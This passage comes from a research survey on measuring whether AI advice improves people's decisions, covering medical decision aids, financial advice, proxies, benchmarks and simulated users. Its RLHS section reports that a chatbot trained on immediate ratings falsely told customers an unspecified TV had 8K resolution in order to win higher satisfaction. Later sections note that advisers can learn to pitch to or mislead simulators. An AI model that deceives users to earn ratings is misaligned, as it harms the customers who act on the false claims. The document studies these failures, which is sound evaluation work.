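Researchers are no closer to agreeing on a measure than they were in 2016. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice. One of those reviews counted 178 measures in 86 trials. The evidence that decision aids teach people about their options is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they lead people to choices that suit them better.

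### Regret and health afterwards

An evaluator can avoid defining a patient's values by asking the patient later whether they regret the decision. Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret between people who used an aid and people who did not. On a 100-point scale, regret averaged 1.23 points lower with an aid, and the interval ran from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. Stacey and colleagues also looked for effects on health outcomes related to patients' preferences, but their summary of the main results gives no figure for these outcomes.

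These standards can give different results, as they did in a trial with seriously ill heart patients who were deciding whether to have a permanent heart pump. Six hospitals introduced decision aids and trained their clinicians to use them. According to *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making*, patients then knew more and made choices that better matched their values, but their regret and quality of life did not differ significantly from those of earlier patients.

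Like other outcomes, regret depends partly on luck, though this averages out in a large randomised trial. People also seldom regret missing an option they didn't know was good, and a large trial doesn't correct for that. If the couple with the mortgage keep their old loan because of the adviser's slipped digit, they may never find out what they missed. Likewise, patients can't regret turning down a good treatment that their adviser never mentioned. Satisfaction has the same weakness, so neither measure can replace a test of what people understood when they chose.

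### Advice that changed what people spent

Changes in behaviour are easier to measure than regret or values, but they don't show whether anyone benefited. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, recruited about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned the recent rate of inflation. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group got both, and the fourth got neither. This design let the researchers separate the effect of people's expectations from the effect of advice about what to do.

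Most people asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. This advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Talking to the assistant did little to change their uncertainty about inflation or their understanding of economics.

Whether people gained from the advice depends on their circumstances. Suppose prices rise by 5% a year and two households respond to the advice by putting off a purchase for a year. One had planned to buy a $20,000 car with savings that earn 2%. A year later the car costs $21,000 and the savings have grown to $20,400, so waiting costs the household $600. The other had planned to spend $1,000 on furniture but uses the money to pay off credit card debt at 20% interest. The furniture costs $50 more a year later, but the household saves $200 in interest.

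An evaluator who recorded only spending would see the same kind of change in both households. Even the first household may have been right to wait, if a member feared losing their job and wanted to keep the savings. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. If so, advice could help them without teaching them any economics, but an evaluator would need a payoff as well as a record of their spending to show that it helped.

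Baldinger (2026) used such a payoff in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, which followed investors on an American wealth management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. The study measured return loss, the expected return that investors give up at a given level of risk by diversifying too little. After investors adopted the assistant, their return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the less diversified portfolios.

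Almost everyone would prefer a higher expected return at the same risk, so it is reasonable to call this an improvement. But investors weren't randomly assigned the assistant, so other changes in how they invested at the time could have contributed. Return loss also doesn't measure whether they took the right amount of risk, which depends on the person.

### Payoffs for different people

When the best choice depends on someone's attitude to risk, an evaluator can calculate payoffs for a range of plausible attitudes. Suppose a saver has three options. A savings account will certainly be worth $50,000. An index fund has an even chance of being worth $100,000 or $35,000, and shares in a single company have an even chance of being worth $110,000 or $20,000.

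Economists often assume that an amount of money w is worth w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) to someone, where γ measures their aversion to risk (when γ is 1, the formula is the logarithm of w). The table shows the guaranteed amount of money that each option is worth, under this formula, to people with different values of γ.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Savings account | Index fund | One company's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
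| 0 | $50,000 | $67,500 | $65,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $59,200 | $46,900 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $51,900 | $33,800 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $46,700 | $27,800 |

The company's shares are not a dominated option, since they could be worth more than either alternative. But everyone in the table would prefer the index fund to the shares, so an evaluator can mark down an adviser who recommends the shares even if the evaluator doesn't know the saver's attitude to risk. The choice between the fund and the account depends on that attitude, and an adviser who recommends the fund to everybody would give the most cautious savers the wrong advice.

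In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of payoff to assess advice over a lifetime. They asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, gave these to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers. They then compared the results with the best plan according to an economic model. Following the advice would bring most people closer to that plan than they are now, with more savings and more money in diversified funds. But they would cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings to draw on, and spend too little in retirement.

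The main weakness of this standard is that the evaluator's assumptions determine what counts as a mistake. A retiree who wants to leave money to their children has good reason to spend slowly, but an evaluator who measures payoff by the retiree's own lifetime spending would count this as a mistake. An evaluator who considers a wider range of preferences is less likely to penalise advice that suits the person, but can rank less of the advice.

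Advice that suits the person can also be hard to distinguish from biased advice. GPT-5.2 recommended putting less money in shares when women had written the requests. Choukhmane and colleagues traced two thirds of the difference to what men and women wrote, which may reflect what they wanted. The other third arose because the model gave different advice when the researchers added a label such as "I am a man" to the same request. Someone's gender is at best weak evidence of how much risk they want to take.

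### Grading the process

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume what people prefer can check whether the advice helps them follow a good process for making the decision. Decision analysts, who help organisations make complicated choices, begin by listing what the organisation wants to achieve. CPA Practice Advisor's *GenAI Falls Short Unless Humans Intervene, Study Finds* (2025) describes how Jay Simon and Johannes Ulrich Siebert compared such lists from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 with lists professional analysts had drawn up for six published studies. Simon and Siebert rated the AI lists on nine criteria, such as whether a list was complete and whether its items overlapped.

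The AI systems' objectives were often reasonable individually, but the lists had gaps and repetitions. They also included objectives that matter only as a means to something else, despite instructions to leave those out. Faults like these can distort a decision. Suppose the carer with the painful knee lists "less pain", "lower cost" and "more money left over", and gives all three the same weight. Money then counts twice as much as pain, even if the carer considers them equally important.

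Ralph Keeney, who pioneered the approach behind the criteria, said that two of the AI lists were better than most individuals could create but not good enough for a proper decision analysis. The lists became shorter and better organised when Simon and Siebert had the models reason step by step and revise their work after criticism.

The study doesn't show that people who start from a better list make better choices. Its criteria reflect how decision analysts think people should decide, and someone can follow every step and still choose badly. Process standards are most useful when the outcome is decades away or people disagree about its value. An evaluator can show someone an objective that the adviser left out and ask whether it matters to them, which is much easier than finding out whether they made the right choice.

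### Steering and informing

A score based on decisions rewards an adviser for getting people to choose a particular option, whether or not they understand why. The chatbot in the fund experiment could lead investors towards either provider, so a high share of correct choices when it promoted the better one did not show that it would inform them honestly. Screening programmes face a similar problem. *Investigating informed choice in screening programmes*, which covers eight countries, reports that some participants worried that the way decision aids present risks and benefits might put people off attending. If a programme graded its leaflets by attendance, a leaflet that left out overdiagnosis might score higher than one that explained it.

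Grading choices by people's own values removes some of this incentive, because pushing everyone towards the same option scores badly when they want different things. But an adviser could also score well by changing people's values. If a doctor persuades a patient that avoiding surgery matters most, and the patient then refuses surgery, the choice matches the patient's values perfectly. Recording values before the advice prevents this, but it also penalises advice that gives people a good reason to change their minds. For example, someone who has never heard of overdiagnosis can't say beforehand how much it matters to them.

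An adviser can steer people towards their own values. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA* describes a decision aid that nudges patients towards options that fit what they said matters to them. Such an aid could score well on how closely patients' choices match their values, even if patients gave the decision little thought. Its developers plan to ask patients what they think of being nudged.

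Another reply to the objection is to test understanding as well as decisions, as many trials of decision aids do. An adviser who gets people to the right option by misleading them would then score lower. The drawback is that some people don't want an explanation. The couple with the mortgage might be happy for a competent adviser just to tell them to refinance.

Evaluators can also use test cases in which the best option varies from person to person, and let the adviser decide what to recommend. An adviser who always pushes the same option will then do badly, and a persuasive one will do well only by working out what is best for each person. This doesn't satisfy people who object to steering even when it leads to good choices, because they care how a person reaches a decision as well as what that person decides.

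### Effects on other people

All these standards measure only how advice affects the person who receives it, but other people may gain or lose too. *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026) describes a field experiment on AI and property tax appeals, in which researchers sent postcards to households that could legally lower their tax by appealing. If advice saves a household $500 in tax, a score based on that household's finances shows a $500 gain. But the local government loses the same amount and has to spend less or collect more from other residents. The new bill may be fairer if the household was paying too much, but the $500 is a transfer, not a gain for the town as a whole.

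Advice that is good for one household can be harmful when many follow it. If a large share of households cut spending at the same time, shops sell less and may lay off staff, including people from those households.

An evaluator can include effects on others in the payoff, but must then decide how much weight to give them. If that weight is too high, the best-scoring adviser might discourage people from making appeals they are entitled to win. Someone who asks for help with a tax bill reasonably expects the adviser to be on their side. Reporting the effects on the person and on everyone else separately at least shows when the two conflict.

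Measuring the effects on others may also require a different kind of experiment. A comparison of households in one town would miss a rise in the town's tax rate, just as an A/B test misses a price rise that affects both groups. An evaluator could detect the tax rise by giving the advice to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, but would need many towns to get a precise estimate.

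## Whether cheaper judgments agree with measured effects

Nobody can run a trial for every new adviser, so evaluators usually rely on proxies. A proxy is a cheaper measure that stands in for the effect of interest, such as an expert's rating of a treatment plan or a model's exam score. To test a proxy, researchers have to measure the same advice both ways and see whether the results agree.

### Care plans from two Nigerian clinics

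The most thorough comparison comes from Kano, in northern Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers, who train for a three-year diploma, see 660 patients at two clinics. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment. Because nobody acted on the health workers' plans, the study couldn't measure whether patients recovered better, so the researchers instead compared the two plans for each patient in four ways.

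The physicians rated both plans for the patients they had just treated, without being told which was the revised one. Because of a software error, they always saw the original plan first during the first few weeks, so the researchers used only the ratings for the 491 later patients. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 patients from written records. The researchers counted how often each plan differed from the physician's own. They also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and checked the plans against the results.

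In response to the comments, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. The academic reviewers also thought the plans had improved, but the physicians who had examined the patients did not. The table compares the reviewers' and physicians' ratings of the plans for the same 59 patients, adjusted for which plan they saw first.

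| | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change in this share after the model's comments | −16 points | −4 points |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The reviewers saw an improvement too large to be chance, while the physicians' ratings are compatible with no change. These 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers picked cases where the physician considered the original plan very harmful or saw a big difference between the two plans. In the larger group, the physicians found errors in 64% of original plans and 63% of revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine (by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%), but they included about 10 useless tests per 100 patients instead of 8.

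The revised plans were hardly any closer to the physicians' own. Before revision, 81% of plans included a prescription the physician didn't give, and 66% lacked one the physician did give. Both figures fell by only about one percentage point.

The laboratory results were mixed. After reading the comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria, which saved money and did no harm. They also dropped one test for a patient who did have it. The model's advice was to confirm a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each came back positive. The 4% yield for anaemia was lower than the 11% the researchers found by broadly screening patients with symptoms. Treatment for the three conditions did not measurably improve.

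### Why the reviewers and the physicians disagreed

Reviewers who see only the treating clinician's notes, as at Penda Health, can't notice what the notes leave out. This limitation explains less here, because the academic reviewers also had the physician's notes and all the test results. They lacked only what the physician had learned but not recorded, such as whether a patient seemed likely to keep taking a medicine.

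Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's comments led health workers to change these patients' care, and the academic reviewers expected more benefit from the changes than the physicians did. The physicians may have doubted that the treatment would work, or considered it irrelevant to a visit for a different problem. But the reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better. The laboratory tests don't show which group was right, since none of them concerned blood pressure.

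Which advice health workers followed may also have mattered. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to classify these changes and found that 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they could barely tell them apart.

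For every 100 patients, this amounts to 74 changes towards the physician's plan and 44 away from it, a net gain of 30. About 23 of the 30 concerned advice to the patient or the notes on symptoms and examinations. Prescriptions accounted for about 10, and the choice of tests got slightly worse. Changes like these could make a record look noticeably better to a reviewer while leaving the patient with much the same tests and medicines.

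Poor notes only partly explained the unhelpful suggestions. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

All these figures use one physician's plan as the standard, so they share the problem of grading advice against a single reference answer. The harm ratings have a similar bias, because physicians estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose if the health worker's plan replaced their own. The physicians also made mistakes, ordering a blood test for only about one in ten of the patients whom the tests showed to be anaemic. A health worker who copied them perfectly would have missed the others too.

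Hostility to AI is a less likely explanation for the physicians' ratings. They identified the revised plan slightly more often than chance, but they tended to rate a plan more favourably when they thought a model had helped with it.

The physicians' ratings therefore don't prove the reviewers wrong. But an evaluator with only the reviewers' ratings would have reported a clear improvement, while three other measures showed little or none. In the Penda trial, too, records were rated better but treatment failures did not clearly change.

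### Trust, preference and influence

Asking people what they think of the advice is cheaper still. Almost all the health workers in Kano approved of it, but an older experiment had already shown how such opinions can mislead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the share of fat was above a given level. A simulated AI made recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong, and explained each one either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

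At the time, researchers often tested explanations by asking people to predict what an AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues compared this proxy task with the real one, using explanations that either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. Among 183 people who predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the similar meals, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. In a separate group who made their own judgments about the meals, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredients.

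Accuracy on the proxy task did not reveal this difference, and on the real task people placed more trust in the explanation that helped them less. The two explanations worked about equally well when the AI was right, so the difference matters most where its errors are common or serious. The researchers suspect that people have to study the explanations to predict the AI but can skim them when making their own decisions. When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention than usual.

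People can think more highly of one adviser than another without being measurably more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The average donation was £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could all be due to chance.

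The experiment shows that a large advantage in ratings can come with little or no difference in what people do. It doesn't show that the advice had no effect, because the data are compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by £10 or raising them by £1, compared with no advice. It also doesn't show whether either kind of adviser helped people decide well, because there is no correct amount to give.

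The conversations suggest why. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The chatbot wrote eight times as many words and gave reasons more often, which may have impressed people without leading them to a different decision. It also endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Testing the chatbot on its own would also have been misleading, because when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

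### Benchmark scores and assisted performance

Developers mostly compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that a model answers alone. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) examined how well those scores predict people's performance when they use a model. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a popular benchmark and had people answer them with and without a chatbot.

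GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. People who used GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people who used Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried each question themselves. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated the difference in accuracy between their users. It was also a poor guide to individual questions. A model's accuracy on a question had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people who used it, and only 0.26 with their improvement over people working alone. Random measurement error can't explain why the first correlation was so weak, since Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been about 0.9 if people with a chatbot were as accurate on each question as the chatbot alone.

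These questions had correct answers, and participants started with the full text of each one. The link was weaker still when people had to describe a medical problem in their own words. Bean and colleagues collected 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their symptom scenarios. The three models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when they consulted the same models. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions about a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it succeeded on the matching scenario. The study had only ten scenarios, some with as few as six exam questions, so it might have missed a modest relationship.

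*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared 13 models by giving them to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Experts graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had.

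People with the weakest models improved on what the model could do alone, while those with the strongest handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. They also had a reason to hurry, because the basic payment for a task was the same however long it took. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%. A benchmark could therefore have predicted who would finish sooner, but not whose work would be better. With only a few dozen people per model, though, the study could have missed a small gain in quality.

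No comparable study has tested whether rubric scores predict how much a model helps people. Some evidence comes from biology tasks with checkable results that AI agents carried out alone. In *scBench-Long* (2026), agents reached the right result in 12% of 1,068 attempts. Among the tenth of attempts with the highest rubric scores, 44% did, so high-scoring attempts were much more likely to succeed, though most still failed.

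*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between rubric scores and success among attempts at the same task. Some models also received higher rubric scores than others even after the researchers controlled for success. This is a particular problem when choosing between advisers, because part of the difference in their scores may reflect style.

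### When a proxy is good enough

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, such as a biomarker measured early in a trial, in place of outcomes like survival. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome isn't enough to justify the substitution. For example, careful health workers may both write fuller notes and treat patients better, so a program that only fills in the notes could leave patients no better off.

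The statistician Prentice's condition rules this out by requiring that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment someone received provides no further information about the outcome.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that someone choosing between versions of an AI system needs a different condition, trial-level surrogacy, which means that across a set of similar changes to the system, a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose each program affects patients only through the notes, but fuller notes lead to better treatment with some programs and to overtreatment with others. Then learning that a new program improves the notes doesn't show whether patients will benefit. Conversely, if programs that improve notes always improve treatment to the same extent by a separate route, improvement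 in the notes predicts the benefit to patients even though the notes have no effect on them.

To check trial-level surrogacy, an evaluator needs past changes with both effects measured. Random error in those measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example of a team improving a customer-support chatbot, the true effects on an offline score account for 60% of the variation in the true effects on customers. Measurement error would lower that figure to 24% in the raw data. An evaluator should therefore correct for this error before rejecting a proxy because of a weak correlation.

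Even with a proxy this good, the team could make few decisions without a live test. Under Schultzberg's rule, the team adopts a change if the offline score leaves a small enough chance that customers won't benefit, drops it if the chance that they will benefit is small enough, and otherwise runs a live test. With a cutoff of 5% for both chances, the formulas and figures in the example imply that the team could skip the live test for only about one change in ten. Measuring the offline score perfectly would raise this to about one in five. In real data from 183 changes in an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy, the offline score was so weakly related to the live result that every change needed a live test under the rule.

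Bias in a model judge is a harder problem than random error. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its mistakes only change the size of the measured effect. If it grades one version more leniently, for instance because the answers are longer, it can score the worse version higher. Grading more answers then makes the result more precise but doesn't correct it.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. An evaluator scores every answer with a cheap judge, gets expensive judgments for a small share of the answers, and uses that share to learn how to predict expensive judgments from cheap scores. For each new system, the evaluator collects a few more expensive judgments to check that the predictions are still right on average. In a test with five systems, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly with expensive judgments for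 5% of the questions. The check also caught a deliberately unhelpful system that the predictions would have overrated. However, the expensive judgments were grades from GPT-5, so the test shows that one judgment of a text can predict another. To evaluate advice, the expensive measure would need to be people's decisions or outcomes.

A proxy can replace measured effects if the two have moved together closely across many earlier changes of the same kind and the new change resembles those. Netflix's early data came reasonably close to this standard, because the company had 200 past tests and the proxy was the same outcome measured sooner. Ratings of care plans fall far short of it, because Kano and Penda provide only a couple of comparisons, and in both the ratings improved much more clearly than anything else measured.

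Evaluators can still use a weaker proxy to decide which advisers to put through a trial, as companies do with offline estimates. Those who adopt changes based on a proxy need to keep measuring the real effects of a random sample of those changes. Otherwise, as Schultzberg points out, the proxy could stop predicting real effects without any visible change in the records.

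## Simulated decision-makers and simulated outcomes

An evaluator who can't afford a trial can still grade advice by the decisions it leads a model to make. In the mortgage example, a language model could play the couple, read the adviser's answer and decide whether to sign. Another model could then simulate the next six years, including any job offer that makes the couple sell early. Using the first model assumes that the simulated couple reacts to a change in the advice as real couples would, including by misreading or ignoring it. Using the second assumes that each choice has the same consequences in the simulation as it would in life.

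Simulation is cheap and fast, and nobody loses real money when the advice contains an error. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) adds that simulation reduces the need for sensitive data about real users. A simulated world can also show how both options would have turned out, which real records can't. Huang and colleagues favour investors simulated by a model mainly because the results are repeatable. With the right settings, a model makes the same trades every time it is given the same text, whereas people differ in expertise, biases and tolerance for risk.

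### Rating advice after the outcome

Companies often train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and usually collect the ratings as soon as the conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of collecting the ratings after a simulated outcome instead, a method they call hindsight simulation.

In their main task, a customer consults an online shop's chatbot about three products, such as televisions, whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the cheapest product that meets it. The language model Llama 3.1 70B plays the customer, who talks to the chatbot and then buys a product or leaves. After learning whether the purchase meets the requirement, the customer compares the chatbot's help with the help from a second shop's chatbot. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons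 and trained a chatbot to behave like the ones the customer preferred. They trained another chatbot in the same way, except that the customer judged the help before learning the outcome.

The payoff is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test conversation, television A cost $1,860 and C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. B cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. The payoff is 1 for buying C and 0.77 for buying A. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

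With simulated customers, training on immediate ratings raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average payoff was −0.71. At least 71% of these customers must have bought something unsuitable, since no other choice has a negative payoff. With hindsight ratings, average satisfaction was 0.41 and the average payoff was 0.18. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered payoffs when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

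Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, each of whom consulted one of two chatbots trained in these ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

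Asking people only at the end of the conversation would have shown no difference between the chatbots, yet people who used the first one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The participants had none of their own money at stake and were shopping to meet a requirement the researchers gave them, so real shoppers might have checked the claims more carefully.

Immediate ratings reward false claims because customers who haven't received the product can rate only what they expect, which the chatbot has just influenced. An honest chatbot leaves the customer expecting to pay $1,438 for an 8K television. A chatbot that lies about B leaves them expecting to pay $1,010 for the same thing, so it gets a better rating, and training makes such lies more common. In decision theory terms, an immediate rating reflects the expected payoff under the customer's beliefs after the conversation,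 while a hindsight rating reflects the payoff in the simulated world, which the chatbot's claims can't change.

Even a crude simulation of the world can help. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own much smaller model to simulate outcomes, the average payoff was 0.12, below 0.18 but far above −0.71. However, the chatbot still influences what people choose, and therefore which errors in the simulation matter. If house prices always rose in the simulation, an adviser could score well by recommending larger mortgages.

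Customers also can't penalise a chatbot for what the simulation doesn't show them. In one conversation, the customer needed adjustable racks, which both dishwasher A ($950) and dishwasher B ($770) had. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. If the customer then learned only that A's racks were adjustable, they would have no reason to complain.

Simulating a purchase is easy because the outcome depends on a feature that is already in the shop's records. For the mortgage, the simulation would have to predict house prices and jobs, and run for long enough. If it stopped after a year, the couple would have saved $1,440 against fees of $4,800, and good advice would look like a mistake. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in payoff between two advisers by at most

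γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest payoffs possible in one step. This limit shrinks exponentially but not necessarily quickly. If the couple discount the future by 0.5% a month, it takes more than eleven years to halve.

### Simulated people and real people

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. Its shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten matches out of ten are consistent with a true rate of agreement with the majority of only about 75%, and the task left little room for disagreement, since everyone had the same stated requirement and at most three products to choose from.

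Simulated and real people agree much less when people have to explain a problem in their own words. Bean and colleagues repeated their study of medical advice with a language model playing the patient and consulting the same three models as the human participants. The simulated patients chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while the real participants did so less than 44.2% and less than 34.5% of the time, respectively. The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing a course of action, and no better at naming conditions.

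Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar gap in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 requests to an AI agent for an airline or a shop. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and rarely complain. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. The people were also playing assigned roles, so real customers may differ even more from the simulators.

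Someone with an assigned goal never has to decide whether they want the product at all. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off a sample of these conversations at several points, had a model write the parent's next message, and compared it with the parent's real message. Another model classified both messages. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the offer and 21.9% showed the parent considering it, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of the simulated messages. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price.

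The simulator's error was largest just after the agent made a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the parent considering the offer. After a neutral question, the shares were almost the same (3.5% and 4.7%).

Chen also added to the prompt that the simulated parent could be impatient or uninterested. This brought average interest close to that of real parents, but the simulated parents were too reluctant when the real parent went on to pay and still slightly too keen otherwise. Chen's conclusion that prompting can't fix the problem is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. Real parents know how interested they are, but the simulator has only their profile and the conversation so far, which aren't enough to identify who will eventually pay. The simulated parents' excess interest after a pitch is better evidence of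 a fault, because that comparison doesn't group parents by what they did later.

Simulators can also misjudge how much people trust advice. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared models' simulated choices with those of people in an earlier experiment, who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. For college mathematics, people relied on 90.1% of confidently worded answers and 14.6% of hesitant ones. One small model relied on 94.8% and 83.3%, and another never relied on any. Across all topics and levels of confidence, the best simulator's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance varied between topics were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no variation would have been off by 4.6. All the models were open models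 from around 2024, so current ones might do better.

In finance, the best comparison between human investors and investors simulated by models is still the small study by Huang and colleagues, in which the two groups did best with different closing reports.

An evaluator who compares two advisers using simulated decision-makers may find a difference where people would show none. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison covering 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Models also tend to exaggerate the size of real effects. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider simulations useful for deciding what to test, but argue that a good match in one experiment doesn't justify replacing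 people in the next.

### Repeatable answers

A fixed model is reliable in the sense that another evaluator can rerun it and get the same result. Even this takes some care, as Wang and Hu found that processing identical prompts in different batches changed a model's answers. Repeating a simulation gives a more precise estimate of what the simulator does, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors about how people behave.

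Chen found that the simulator's errors were large after a pitch and small after a neutral question. Comparing two advisers with such a simulator would therefore be biased towards an adviser who pitches, whereas a constant error would cancel out.

Too little variation in simulated decisions can also hide differences between advisers. In Bean and colleagues' simulation, accuracy over ten attempts was either 0% or 100% in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model. Suppose one adviser's answer convinces 60 of 100 couples to refinance and another's convinces 90. A simulator that always makes the more common choice would refinance every time with either answer, so the two advisers would get the same score. An evaluator therefore needs to measure some of the human variation that Huang and colleagues regard as noise.

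### Training an adviser on a simulated score

Errors in a simulator do more damage when developers use its scores to improve an adviser. Suppose they try 100 versions that are all equally good, and the simulator's score for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The version with the highest score will look about 12.5 points better than it is. Running the same simulator again won't reveal the mistake if each error comes from a consistent bias, such as overrating advice that contains a certain phrase.

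In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements made against a simulator carry over to people. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the first assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the second to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. These are preferences about text, so the study doesn't show whether either assistant would improve anyone's decisions.

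An adviser can also learn to persuade. If it trained on Chen's simulated parents, it would learn to pitch, because pitching seems to work so well on them. A more faithful simulator would remove that quirk, but an adviser could still mislead it, just as it could mislead real people. Even hindsight ratings penalize an exaggeration only if it leads to a bad result. If an adviser overstates the savings to a couple who should refinance anyway, they do well and have no complaint, even though it steered them instead of informing them.

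### Checking simulations with real people

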